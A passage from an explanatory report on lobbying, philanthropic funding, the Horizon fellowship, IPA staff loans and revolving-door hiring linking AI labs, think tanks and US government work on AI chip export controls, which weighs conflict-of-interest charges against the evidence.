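| Anthropic | $0.36 million | $1.6 million | about $1.93 million | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | $0.56 million | $1 million | about $1.22 million | $2.22 million |

The Revolving Door Project also reports that Anthropic paid $1.54 million to outside lobbying firms and OpenAI paid $660,000. Adding these amounts to the totals could count the same dollars twice, since a company's own disclosure normally includes what it pays outside lobbyists.

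The filings list subjects but don't divide the spending among them, so they don't show how much of it concerned China. Anthropic listed export controls in the first quarter, alongside energy, permitting, procurement and its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models. That dispute alone would have been reason enough to hire more lobbyists. OpenAI's topics included copyright, cybersecurity and cloud computing. Nvidia and its competitor AMD both lobbied on changes to export control rules, and Axios found that they kept their spending steady from 2025. Nvidia didn't need a record lobbying budget because its chief executive could make the company's case himself.

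These sums are also small by the industry's standards. Meta spent $7.1 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, twice what Anthropic spent in six months. If lobbying budgets decided chip policy, larger spenders such as Meta would have more influence over it than the frontier labs.

The companies and their executives put more into elections than into lobbying. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). That is nearly six times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. OpenAI executives helped found and fund a rival group, Leading the Future, which supports AI-friendly candidates in both parties. It is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate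 with candidates.

These committees disagree mainly about domestic regulation, so their budgets are little evidence of how much support chip controls have. Export policy comes up mostly indirectly, when a candidate argues that domestic rules would help China. A backer of Public First Action might want strict chip controls, an agreement with Beijing, or both.

Partisan donations may matter more. Moskovitz gave $38 million to a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris in 2024. In 2025, a former Trump official, speaking anonymously to the Washington Examiner, described Anthropic as a haven for Biden officials and called for scrutiny of its government work. The company has since paid Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with links to Trump, and in May 2026 gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association. Republican officials who distrust Anthropic's donors have a reason to discount its advice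 on chips, regardless of the advice's merits.

### The conflict-of-interest charge

Critics have made the charge in two forms, and the better-known one concerns the licensing of AI companies rather than China. In 2023, Coefficient Giving was paying the salaries of congressional and agency fellows through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, while Congress considered whether to license companies that build advanced AI. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that the funding was a conflict of interest because of the funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would lock in those companies' advantage because few others could comply.

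Levine said it was misguided to think that money motivated the funder or its grantees. He argued that such rules would impose costs specifically on rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller developers, who build less dangerous systems. Many experts disputed this. But the labs disagreed about licensing, which a simple story about donors and profits would not predict. Altman urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed it because it looked like "picking winners".

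On export controls, the charge is that people with ties to Anthropic's investors wrote rules that handicap its Chinese competitors. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, came close to making this charge in 2024 in letters to federal agencies that named Moskovitz. He argued that AI companies were shaping the Biden administration's policy from the inside to limit competition. Buchanan, who worked on the chip controls at the White House, told the Washington Examiner that he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

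The dates weaken the financial version of this charge. Coefficient Giving committed its first $55 million before CSET launched in early 2019, and CSET published its best-known paper on AI chips a year before the pandemic chip shortages became front-page news. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, so neither the grant nor the paper could have been meant to protect an investment in it. The $42 million extension and the Anthropic investment both date from 2021, so the objection is stronger from then on, although the extension continued existing support.

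In their replies, the think tanks mainly addressed whether donors dictate findings. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis, and that the 2023 gifts did not affect its recommendations. CSET's Tessa Baker said it kept "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers focus on harms AI already causes. CNAS's Alexa Whaley said it takes no institutional positions and accepts money from a broad range of sources for purposes that fit its mission.

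Even if all of this is true, a donor can still have a good deal of influence. Someone has to decide which subjects get a team and which researchers get a salary before there are any findings to protect. CNAS has no institutional view on licensing, but Coefficient Giving chose to fund work by Scharre, who later argued for licensing. CSET's former director Dewey Murdick gave a stronger reply when the 2021 money arrived. He said that experts set the center's research agenda and that long-term funding freed them from short deadlines. A five-year grant does protect researchers from a donor's short-term changes of mind, though less so as the renewal date approaches.

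The funder has been fairly open about what it wants. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, listed the export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment among the arguable examples of concrete progress on the worst AI risks. He credited such progress to dozens of people who had worked mostly behind the scenes for years. He was giving a personal view and did not claim that his employer had paid for the controls. But he was in charge of AI governance grants, and any applicant who read the post would know that he regarded the controls as a success.

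The same discussion contains better evidence that a donor's preferences can limit who gets funded. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told his organisation that it did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. He added that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors and that Good Ventures did pay for plenty of work that engages Republicans. The real shortage, he said, was of promising proposals. A critic replied that Good Ventures supplied around 95 per cent of the giving the organisation influenced, so its refusals discouraged people from starting right-of-centre groups. Muehlhauser said the figure was incorrect, including for his own team.

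Later figures support him on the overall number. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, of which more than $200 million, or roughly a fifth, came from donors other than Good Ventures. But that share covers every cause the organisation supports, and money that another donor gave for malaria can't go to a group lobbying Republicans on chips.

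### What a grant can show about a conclusion

In April 2023, the month of the $5.5 million gift to RAND, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Hiday told Politico that the draft was not final, and Alstott had stressed that it was not a RAND report.

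Alstott may well have held the same view a year earlier, since a detailed proposal takes time to write and he had already worked on technology policy in the White House alongside Matheny. If the money had an effect, it was more likely to give people like him more colleagues, more time and a respected institution to work from than to buy their opinions. The Washington Examiner, which criticized the CSET hires, acknowledges that donors often back people who already agree with them.

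A donor's influence over a conclusion is more plausible when the donor supplies much of the recipient's income, because refusing a donor who supplies 97 per cent is much harder than refusing one who supplies less than 1 per cent. The grant's conditions also matter. A grant for a named study gives the donor more control over the subject than general support does, while money at a chief executive's discretion mainly gives that executive more control. These features do not prove influence. Proof would require evidence such as a draft that changed after a donor saw it, a grant agreement that required a particular finding, or a researcher who lost funding after reaching a conclusion the donor disliked. The public record on chip controls contains no such example.

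CSET's change of donors offers a rough test of whether its views depended on its early funder's preferences. If they did, its work on China might have softened as Coefficient Giving dropped off the donor list and Google and Nvidia appeared. There is little sign of that in 2025. That November, CSET analyst Hanna Dohmen told CNBC that China's chip production still lagged significantly because of American and allied export controls on chipmaking equipment. CSET also says that its study of nearly 3,000 Chinese military contracts informed congressional oversight of chip exports. This is consistent with its researchers believing what they write, but the evidence is weak. The old grant may not have run out, many of the staff were the same, and nobody would expect a gift the size of Nvidia's to bring much influence.

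### Money from Anthropic's listing

So far, the donors with links to Anthropic have mostly been people who got rich elsewhere, but that is about to change. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the November 2026 listing price, and that the company plans to put 5 per cent of its stock into a public benefit fund. At the listing valuation, that 5 per cent is worth about $75 billion. One per cent of either sum would exceed the roughly $142 million that Coefficient Giving has spent on CSET, RAND and CNAS combined.

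Coefficient Giving is likely to handle part of the money. Smith reports that it is a favourite of Anthropic executives, though its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told him that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' valuations. The same problem applies to research on export controls. A think tank that took money from Anthropic's shareholders to study chip sales to China would be working for people who gain if Chinese labs fall behind. Even if the donors were sincere about the security case, readers would have trouble knowing how much weight to give the research.

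Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, found that groups working on AI differ in how they handle money from AI companies and their staff. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI systems, accepts money from large labs, and several other nonprofits have published no policy on gifts from lab employees. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it supplies a large share of AI safety funding and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Anthropic's staff would be poorly placed to do that, since many of them share Coefficient's outlook and know many of the same people. Many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so the think tanks have a few months to decide what donations they will accept.

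## How do fellowships and loaned staff place people in government?

Donors can pay for people as well as research. A think tank's report may go unread, but an expert working in a Senate office will probably see a bill while there is still time to change it. Such experts enter government in two main ways. Under a fellowship, an outside organisation recruits an expert and pays them to work in a government office for a year or two. Under an Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment, an agency borrows someone who stays employed by a university or nonprofit. Critics of the AI network often treat the two as the same, though they have different rules and can involve people of very different seniority.

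### How the Horizon Fellowship works

The best-known AI fellowship grew out of a hiring problem at CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had worked for a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, helped launch CSET and recruit its staff. He explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he kept meeting people who understood the technology but had never worked in policy, and that it was safer to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to run a fellowship on a trial basis until Zwetsloot could set up his own nonprofit. Open Philanthropy advertised the fellowship in 2021 and recommended $2,869,940 for a first cohort of 15, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022). That is about $191,000 per fellow, including running costs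 and payments to some hosts. Zwetsloot's nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, then took over the fellowship.

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort, which sets out the process:

1. Horizon selects people through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. They don't need policy experience. They apply to work in the executive branch, Congress or a think tank, though junior fellows can go only to think tanks.
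2. From January to March the new fellows train part-time and remotely. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting dozens of people in the field.
3. In April and May they look for a host. Fellows decide which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Most get several offers.
4. They usually start work in the summer. Horizon pays them, and the host supervises and directs what they do. Junior fellows stay for six months and the others for twelve, with a possible second term.

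Horizon's junior fellows earn $78,000, its fellows $130,000 and its senior fellows, a level it has just added, at least $190,000. Each also gets $17,000 towards benefits. In 2023 junior fellows earned $70,000 and fellows $105,000, and Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that paying too much would attract people who wouldn't later work for a government wage. The senior salary is harder to reconcile with that concern, since it exceeds the $174,000 that ordinary members of Congress earn.

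According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), more than 80 Horizon fellows had taken up full-time posts since 2022, and the institute was training and placing another 35 in 2026, its largest cohort. Over 90 per cent of former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, including at the State Department and the Pentagon. These later jobs may matter more than the fellowship year itself, because a fellow who stays in Washington can be running an office ten years later, when people may no longer remember who paid for the first job.

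Horizon also runs a second programme, the Career Accelerator, which began in 2025. It offers part-time remote mentoring and grants of up to $100,000 to people trying to get into AI policy. The first two cohorts had more than 60 participants, and Horizon planned to take at least 100 to 150 a year.

### Who pays Horizon

Zwetsloot always meant Open Philanthropy to be one of several funders. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon, drawn from tax filings for 2022 to 2024.

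| Source of grants, 2022–2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund | $11.9 million | 40% |
| Charities that mainly pass on other people's gifts | $17.7 million | 59% |
| All others | $0.5 million | 2% |

The middle row consists of the National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, Vanguard Charitable and two smaller bodies. They offer donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to a charity, takes the tax deduction and later recommends where the money should go. The public filing names the charity, not the donor. Such funds supplied 97 per cent of the grants recorded for 2024, so outsiders can't tell whether Horizon greatly diversified its funding or some of the same people gave through these funds instead.

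Horizon says it works independently of its donors and turns down money from anyone who seems to want the fellowship to bring about a particular policy. The rule is sensible, but it wouldn't exclude a donor who expected AI specialists in government to favour the policies that donor wanted.

### Other fellowships

This model is older than Horizon. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, has sent scientists to Congress since 1973 and also places them in federal agencies. TechCongress places technologists, but only in Congress. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which Coefficient Giving funds, also runs a fellowship, but it trains people in policy research and doesn't place them in government offices.

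| Programme | Cohort | Where fellows work |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 35 in 2026 | Congress, agencies, think tanks |
| TechCongress | 15 in 2026 | Congress |
| AAAS | 30 in Congress in 2019, plus others in agencies | Congress, agencies |
| IAPS | 28 in 2026 | Research projects |

Congressional offices want more fellows than they can get. When Open Philanthropy advertised its programme in 2021, it noted that 100 congressional offices had been interested in the 30 AAAS fellows of 2019, and that TechCongress had received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020. An office that can't afford an AI expert will take one from whoever offers, and the organisations that recruit fellows decide what sort of expert is available.

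The programmes are also linked to one another. Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. It also runs a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Many past participants have joined that think tank's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship or one of Horizon's own programmes, according to Harvard University's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026), which is addressed to prospective applicants. Horizon's ties therefore extend well into Republican Washington. These ties make the network denser, but they connect people who often disagree.

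The IAPS cohort is more international than the others. Its 28 members include a German local politician, an Australian official and an employee of the UK AI Security Institute, none of whom is an obvious candidate for a job at the Commerce Department. Only one biography in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* mentions export controls. Another fellow has worked on emerging technology for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. A third studies when racing towards advanced AI stops being in the racer's own interest, which suggests that the programme does not recruit people to promote the race.

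### What Politico found

Horizon was little known until October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows across Washington. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators leading work on AI legislation under majority leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI companies, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Photographs from a closed Senate meeting with technology executives in September 2023 show at least two of the fellows.

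Some of these fellows appear to have worked mainly on issues other than AI legislation. Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little involvement in AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Heinrich's spokesperson said that senior staff always supervised the fellow and that the senator made the decisions.

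Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy welcomed people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-term effects of technology. It also said that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. The wording about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's fellowship page when Politico checked.

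The document was less secret than this suggests. Open Philanthropy's public call in 2021 had already sought people with an interest, experience or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, and had asked each applicant for a statement of motivation. People can be interested in a risk without believing it is large, but those who think AI catastrophe is science fiction seldom apply for a fellowship advertised in those terms. Self-selection alone would therefore have tilted the applicants towards taking the risk seriously, even if nobody asked what they believed.

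Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the organisation had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows, even while it housed the programme. Zwetsloot gives the same account. Under the terms advertised in 2021, though, a fellow could renew for a second term only if both Open Philanthropy and the host agreed, so the funder had a formal say in who stayed, whether or not it used that power.

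The critics Politico interviewed feared that Congress would worry about human extinction and neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. That complaint doesn't imply anything about China policy, because someone who fears AI catastrophe may want to deny China chips, negotiate limits with Beijing or slow everyone down. About two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* made a charge about China. It argued that many effective altruists support chip controls because they fear that China would develop AI carelessly and put it to military use. Evidence that a fellow fits the first charge doesn't show that the fellow also fits the second.

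### Staff on loan

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets the head of a federal agency borrow staff from state and local governments, universities and certain nonprofits, or lend staff to them. An IPA assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. Borrowed staff either take a temporary federal appointment or stay on their home employer's payroll, in which case the agency may reimburse the employer for all, part or none of their pay.

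The 1970 act does not cover a senator's office. Its definition of a federal agency covers the executive branch, the courts and a few bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The government's personnel office can add "similar agencies", but the definition does not list members' offices or congressional committees. Politico nevertheless wrote that the act lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill, and *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) and the Washington Examiner repeated the claim. Congressional fellows work under House and Senate ethics rules, which allow offices to host people whom someone else pays. Stopping outside funding of fellows in Congress would require changing those rules rather than the 1970 act.

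The main federal conflict-of-interest law bars people on loan to an agency from working on matters that would directly affect their own finances or those of their home employer, but it does not mention the employer's donors. A professor on loan, for example, couldn't rule on a grant to their own university but could work on a policy that a large donor to the university cares about.

The case of Ben Buchanan, who later worked on the chip controls, drew attention to this practice. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on government records it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and used an IPA assignment to bring in Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it at the end of each month.

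Through the reimbursement, taxpayers covered Buchanan's salary while he was in government. This undercuts the idea that a donor put him on the White House payroll, although Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's money at the time. The records do show a hiring tie, in which one former CSET colleague chose another. Buchanan also kept a job to return to at Georgetown, which may have given him a reason to stay on good terms with the university, though many professors who take leave for public service are in the same position.

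Buchanan answered that Congress had passed the act to bring technical academics into government, and that both President Biden and President Trump had used it to hire AI experts. His last point is a good reply to the charge that using the act is a Democratic trick. It doesn't settle whether an official should fill posts from the institute he used to run, a fair question under either president.

### The objections and the replies

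Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. Because Open Philanthropy had an interest in nearly all of AI policy, this rule would have barred most AI fellows from the work that offices wanted them for. Congress would then have had to hire its own experts or do without. Zwetsloot said that he, too, would prefer permanent expert staff and hoped that programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

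David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked only for full disclosure of where the fellows come from. He thought that paying them through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their links to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism and AI companies. Horizon does publish its fellows' names and hosts, which Politico used to trace them, but its funding is harder to trace. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share still came from Open Philanthropy, and the rise of donor-advised funds has since made that share harder to determine. Skaggs had the stronger argument, because a senator who takes on a fellow free of charge should be able to find out who is paying.

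In a series of letters to federal agencies in 2024, Senator Ted Cruz objected to the Biden administration's use of IPA assignments to bring in people who made AI policy. He said there were reasonable concerns that they were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". Cruz was right that the act applies to agencies. But the funding ties alone don't prove his claim about whom the policy served, because the same records would exist if the officials had already held those views. Cruz does not dispute the shortage of expertise that fellowships are meant to fix. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, quotes him complaining that on AI Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing".

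Horizon says in its defence that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum, and that the hosts decide what fellows do. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which supports the claim of balance between the parties. But party balance is only a rough guide to balance on China, since each party has members who want strict chip controls. Levine, replying for Open Philanthropy, said that many of the groups it funds on AI policy don't particularly share its worries about catastrophe. He and Zwetsloot also pointed out that TechCongress and AAAS place fellows in Congress. However, AAAS draws on many scientific societies to pay for its congressional fellows, whereas Horizon's first cohort relied on one foundation.

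### How many worked on China, and what could they decide?

In 2025, the Washington Examiner found two fellow profiles on Horizon's website that mentioned export controls. One fellow had worked at the House Foreign Affairs Committee on "supporting export controls". The other, a data scientist, had worked at BIS, studying whether the controls could reduce risks from AI and biology combined. Both received offers to stay in government.

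Two out of more than 80 placements is very few, though it is a minimum because a short profile can leave out most of what a person did. Past hosts include the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. While Banks's office had a Horizon fellow, it worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers serve American customers before foreign ones. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but the final law left it out.

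Banks's office did not reply when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write the bill. Banks had been a well-known China hawk in the House for years, so he had little need for a fellow to suggest the subject. A fellow could still have improved the bill's drafting or made it happen sooner. Establishing this would require the drafts or an interview with someone who was there.

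TechCongress, like Horizon, places fellows close to this subject. Its *Where They're Serving* lists export controls among the topics the 2026 cohort would advise on. According to TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, one fellow with a stated interest in export controls and competition with China joined the Republican staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another joined the majority staff of the House committee on China. Those committees evidently want technical help with China policy and accept it from more than one fellowship program.

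The first Horizon cohort's placements can't explain the chip controls of October 2022. Ten of its 15 members went to think tanks and other nonprofits. The other five went to Senator Heinrich's office, a Senate subcommittee on space and science, the cybersecurity agency, the health department and the Pentagon's policy office. None went to Commerce, which wrote the rule. Only the Pentagon post was plausibly close to work on the rule, and nothing public connects that fellow with chips. The placements also began in 2022, when the NSC and the departments were already arguing over the controls.

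Fellows can write first drafts, but they can't vote, sign a rule or approve a licence. Open Philanthropy told applicants in 2021 that congressional fellows would draft legislation, prepare for hearings, brief members and build coalitions. The person who does that work often decides which options a busy senator sees. This influence is easy to override, though, and people with opposing views have far more direct access. For example, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

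The fellows also don't all agree. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that they held a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against apocalyptic predictions and heavy regulation of AI. The source's account is weak evidence because of that connection, but the essays are public. Horizon could run a much better test by using its own files to compare fellows' views on chip controls, before and after their posts, with those of finalists who narrowly missed out. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

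Fellows may soon have more say in decisions. In the summer of 2026, Horizon launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to place experienced people in executive branch offices as fast as possible. Pay starts at $170,000, or $250,000 for senior fellows, and the fellowship seeks expertise in areas including US-China policy, according to Ogar (2026), in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*. Horizon expects senior fellows to play senior roles in their host offices, so it will be much harder to describe them as junior staff who only write drafts.

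## Who has moved between AI companies, think tanks and government?

Fellows and borrowed staff mostly support decision-makers. Decision-makers and the heads of institutes that advise them also change jobs, and some hold two posts at once. Since 2025, the frontier labs have hired former Biden officials, while investors and technology executives have taken posts under President Trump. Leading think-tank figures have also helped oversee OpenAI and Anthropic.

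### From government to the AI companies

The largest count of officials leaving for the AI industry comes from the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence in the executive branch. On 3 August 2026 the group published a tracker of 98 senior Biden officials who had joined the industry, and within a week the total had passed 100. OpenAI had hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14, Meta 9 and the defence software company Palantir 3, while about half worked elsewhere.

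The Revolving Door Project searched for people who had served in Biden's executive branch and now worked for an AI company or sat on its board. Its researchers judged seniority by job title and scope of work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. The group defines the AI industry broadly, to include chip makers, cloud companies, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI start-ups. The list can include people who don't work on AI policy. For example, one of the nine people at Meta manages a child safety project.

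The tracker lists only former officials who went to AI companies. Without a comparison group, it can't show whether Biden's staff chose AI more often than banking or law, or more often than officials from other administrations did. A hundred people would be only 2.5 per cent of an administration's 4,000 or so political appointees. The share could be far higher among the few dozen officials who handled AI and chips, the group that matters for China policy, but nobody seems to have counted them.

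The Revolving Door Project wants the next Democratic president to keep these people out of senior AI jobs. This aim helps explain why the group counted Biden's officials, whom it expects to return to power with the Democrats. It is no reason to doubt the names, since anyone can check them. The group also concedes that Trump's cuts to the civil service may have forced out some career officials who had planned to stay.

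In an accompanying newsletter, the Revolving Door Project names eight of the 36 people at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Person | Post under Biden | Later employer | Known work on chips or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Dwyer | Commerce, CHIPS Program Office | OpenAI | Subsidies for chip factories |
| Benjamin Schwartz | Commerce, CHIPS Program Office | OpenAI | National security side of the same subsidies |
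| Katrina Mulligan | Pentagon | OpenAI | None stated |
| Sasha Baker | Pentagon and NSC | OpenAI | None stated |
| Tarun Chhabra | NSC | Anthropic | The 2022 chip controls |
| Benjamin Della Rocca | NSC | Anthropic | None stated |
| Kristine Lee | NSC | Anthropic | None stated |
| Joel Meyer | Homeland Security | Anthropic | None stated |

Three of the eight had worked on chips, and only Chhabra is known to have worked on export controls. Dwyer and Schwartz worked on factory subsidies, though those grants limited how far the recipients could expand in China. Others in the table may have handled China at the NSC or the Pentagon, so three is a minimum. The other 28 people may not show the same proportion, because the group presumably named the people it found most interesting.

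Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, has a looser tie to the labs. She co-leads RAISE US, a nonprofit that promotes retraining for workers whose jobs AI may replace. Its partners include OpenAI and Anthropic.

The companies have recruited Republicans too. OpenAI hired Dean Ball, who was a main author of Trump's AI Action Plan while working at OSTP, to start on 6 July 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that he would lead a new team studying the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs and the relationship between labs, governments and society. Between leaving the White House in August 2025 and joining OpenAI, Ball worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, the right-leaning think tank that runs a workshop with Horizon.

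Anthropic added Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board in early 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* places the appointment in the context of the company's public quarrel with David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, who had called an essay by Anthropic's Jack Clark "fearmongering".

Anthropic's hiring of several former Biden staff had annoyed people working on AI in the Trump administration, according to Varnham O'Regan in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. This gave the company reason to want a Republican in its top government relations job. It then came close to hiring one, but called off the hire and promoted Sarah Heck from inside.

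Anthropic's hires count against the idea that companies recruit former officials to gain access, because hiring the predecessors of the people in power was a poor way to reach them. The Revolving Door Project argues that AI companies are hedging by recruiting Democrats now to prepare for a later Democratic administration. The dates fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that a change of president put many experienced people on the job market at once.

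Paul Christiano has worked in nearly every kind of institution in this network. He led safety research at OpenAI, founded a research nonprofit, and in 2023 became one of the first trustees of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board. He left that post in 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested AI models. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) describes criticism that AI companies recruit such officials to influence regulation. But Christiano was a well-known safety researcher before he entered government, and both the government and AI companies had few people with his background to choose from.

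AI labs also hire former intelligence officers, mainly for security rather than lobbying. The labs expect foreign governments to try to steal their technology, and these officers know how such thefts work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and the company's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency.

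Anthropic also has a national security advisory council, whose members include the former Republican senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Such a council is closer to policy work than a security department is. Blunt's membership alone doesn't show whether the company wants his judgement, his contacts or the use of his name.

### From investors and companies to government

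Biden's best-known AI officials came mainly from universities and think tanks, while Trump's came mainly from venture capital and technology companies. Some of Trump's had worked in his first administration.

| Person | Earlier employers | Post in Trump's second term | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | PayPal, Craft Ventures | White House adviser on AI and crypto | January 2025 to March 2026 |
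| Sriram Krishnan | Andreessen Horowitz | White House senior policy adviser on AI | From January 2025; planned to leave by end of June 2026 |
| Michael Kratsios | Clarium Capital, Thiel Capital, Scale AI | Director of OSTP | From March 2025 |
| Jacob Helberg | Google, Palantir | Under secretary of state for economic affairs | From October 2025 |
| Scott Kupor | Andreessen Horowitz | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | From July 2025 |

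Sacks and Krishnan later backed wider sales of American chips abroad. Krishnan had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and in Elon Musk's xAI. Kratsios was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, then joined Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and works for the Pentagon. Helberg advised Palantir's chief executive.

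These careers overlap as well. Of the ten possible pairs in the table, only Kupor and Krishnan worked at the same firm, which gives a density of 0.10. The investor Peter Thiel, however, co-founded PayPal and Palantir and started Clarium and Thiel Capital. Counting his companies as one institution links Sacks, Kratsios and Helberg and raises the density to 0.40. The five Biden officials who worked on technology policy had a density of 0.60 from their CSET ties alone. The comparison is rough, because neither list follows a fixed selection rule and Kupor's job has little to do with chips. But it suggests that the people who wrote the chip controls are not the only officials to form a cluster of former colleagues.

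Helberg and Sacks both had links to Thiel's companies, but they held different positions on China. Helberg was a prominent China hawk before he joined the State Department and had sat on a commission that advises Congress on the security risks of trade with China. Sacks, a technology investor, thought American companies should sell more widely.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, said in December 2024 that he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago helping Trump choose staff, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026). This is unusually direct evidence of how hiring ties form, though Andreessen may have exaggerated his part, and the statement doesn't show whom he recommended. Common Dreams lists a third person from his firm, Peter Bowman-Davis, who served as acting chief AI officer at the health department. Kupor's agency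 oversees hiring across the government and sets the rules for IPA assignments, a practice Republicans had attacked under Biden.

Musk ran xAI while leading the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, until he stepped back in May 2025. His cuts helped push civil servants out of their jobs, and AI companies were among the employers hiring.

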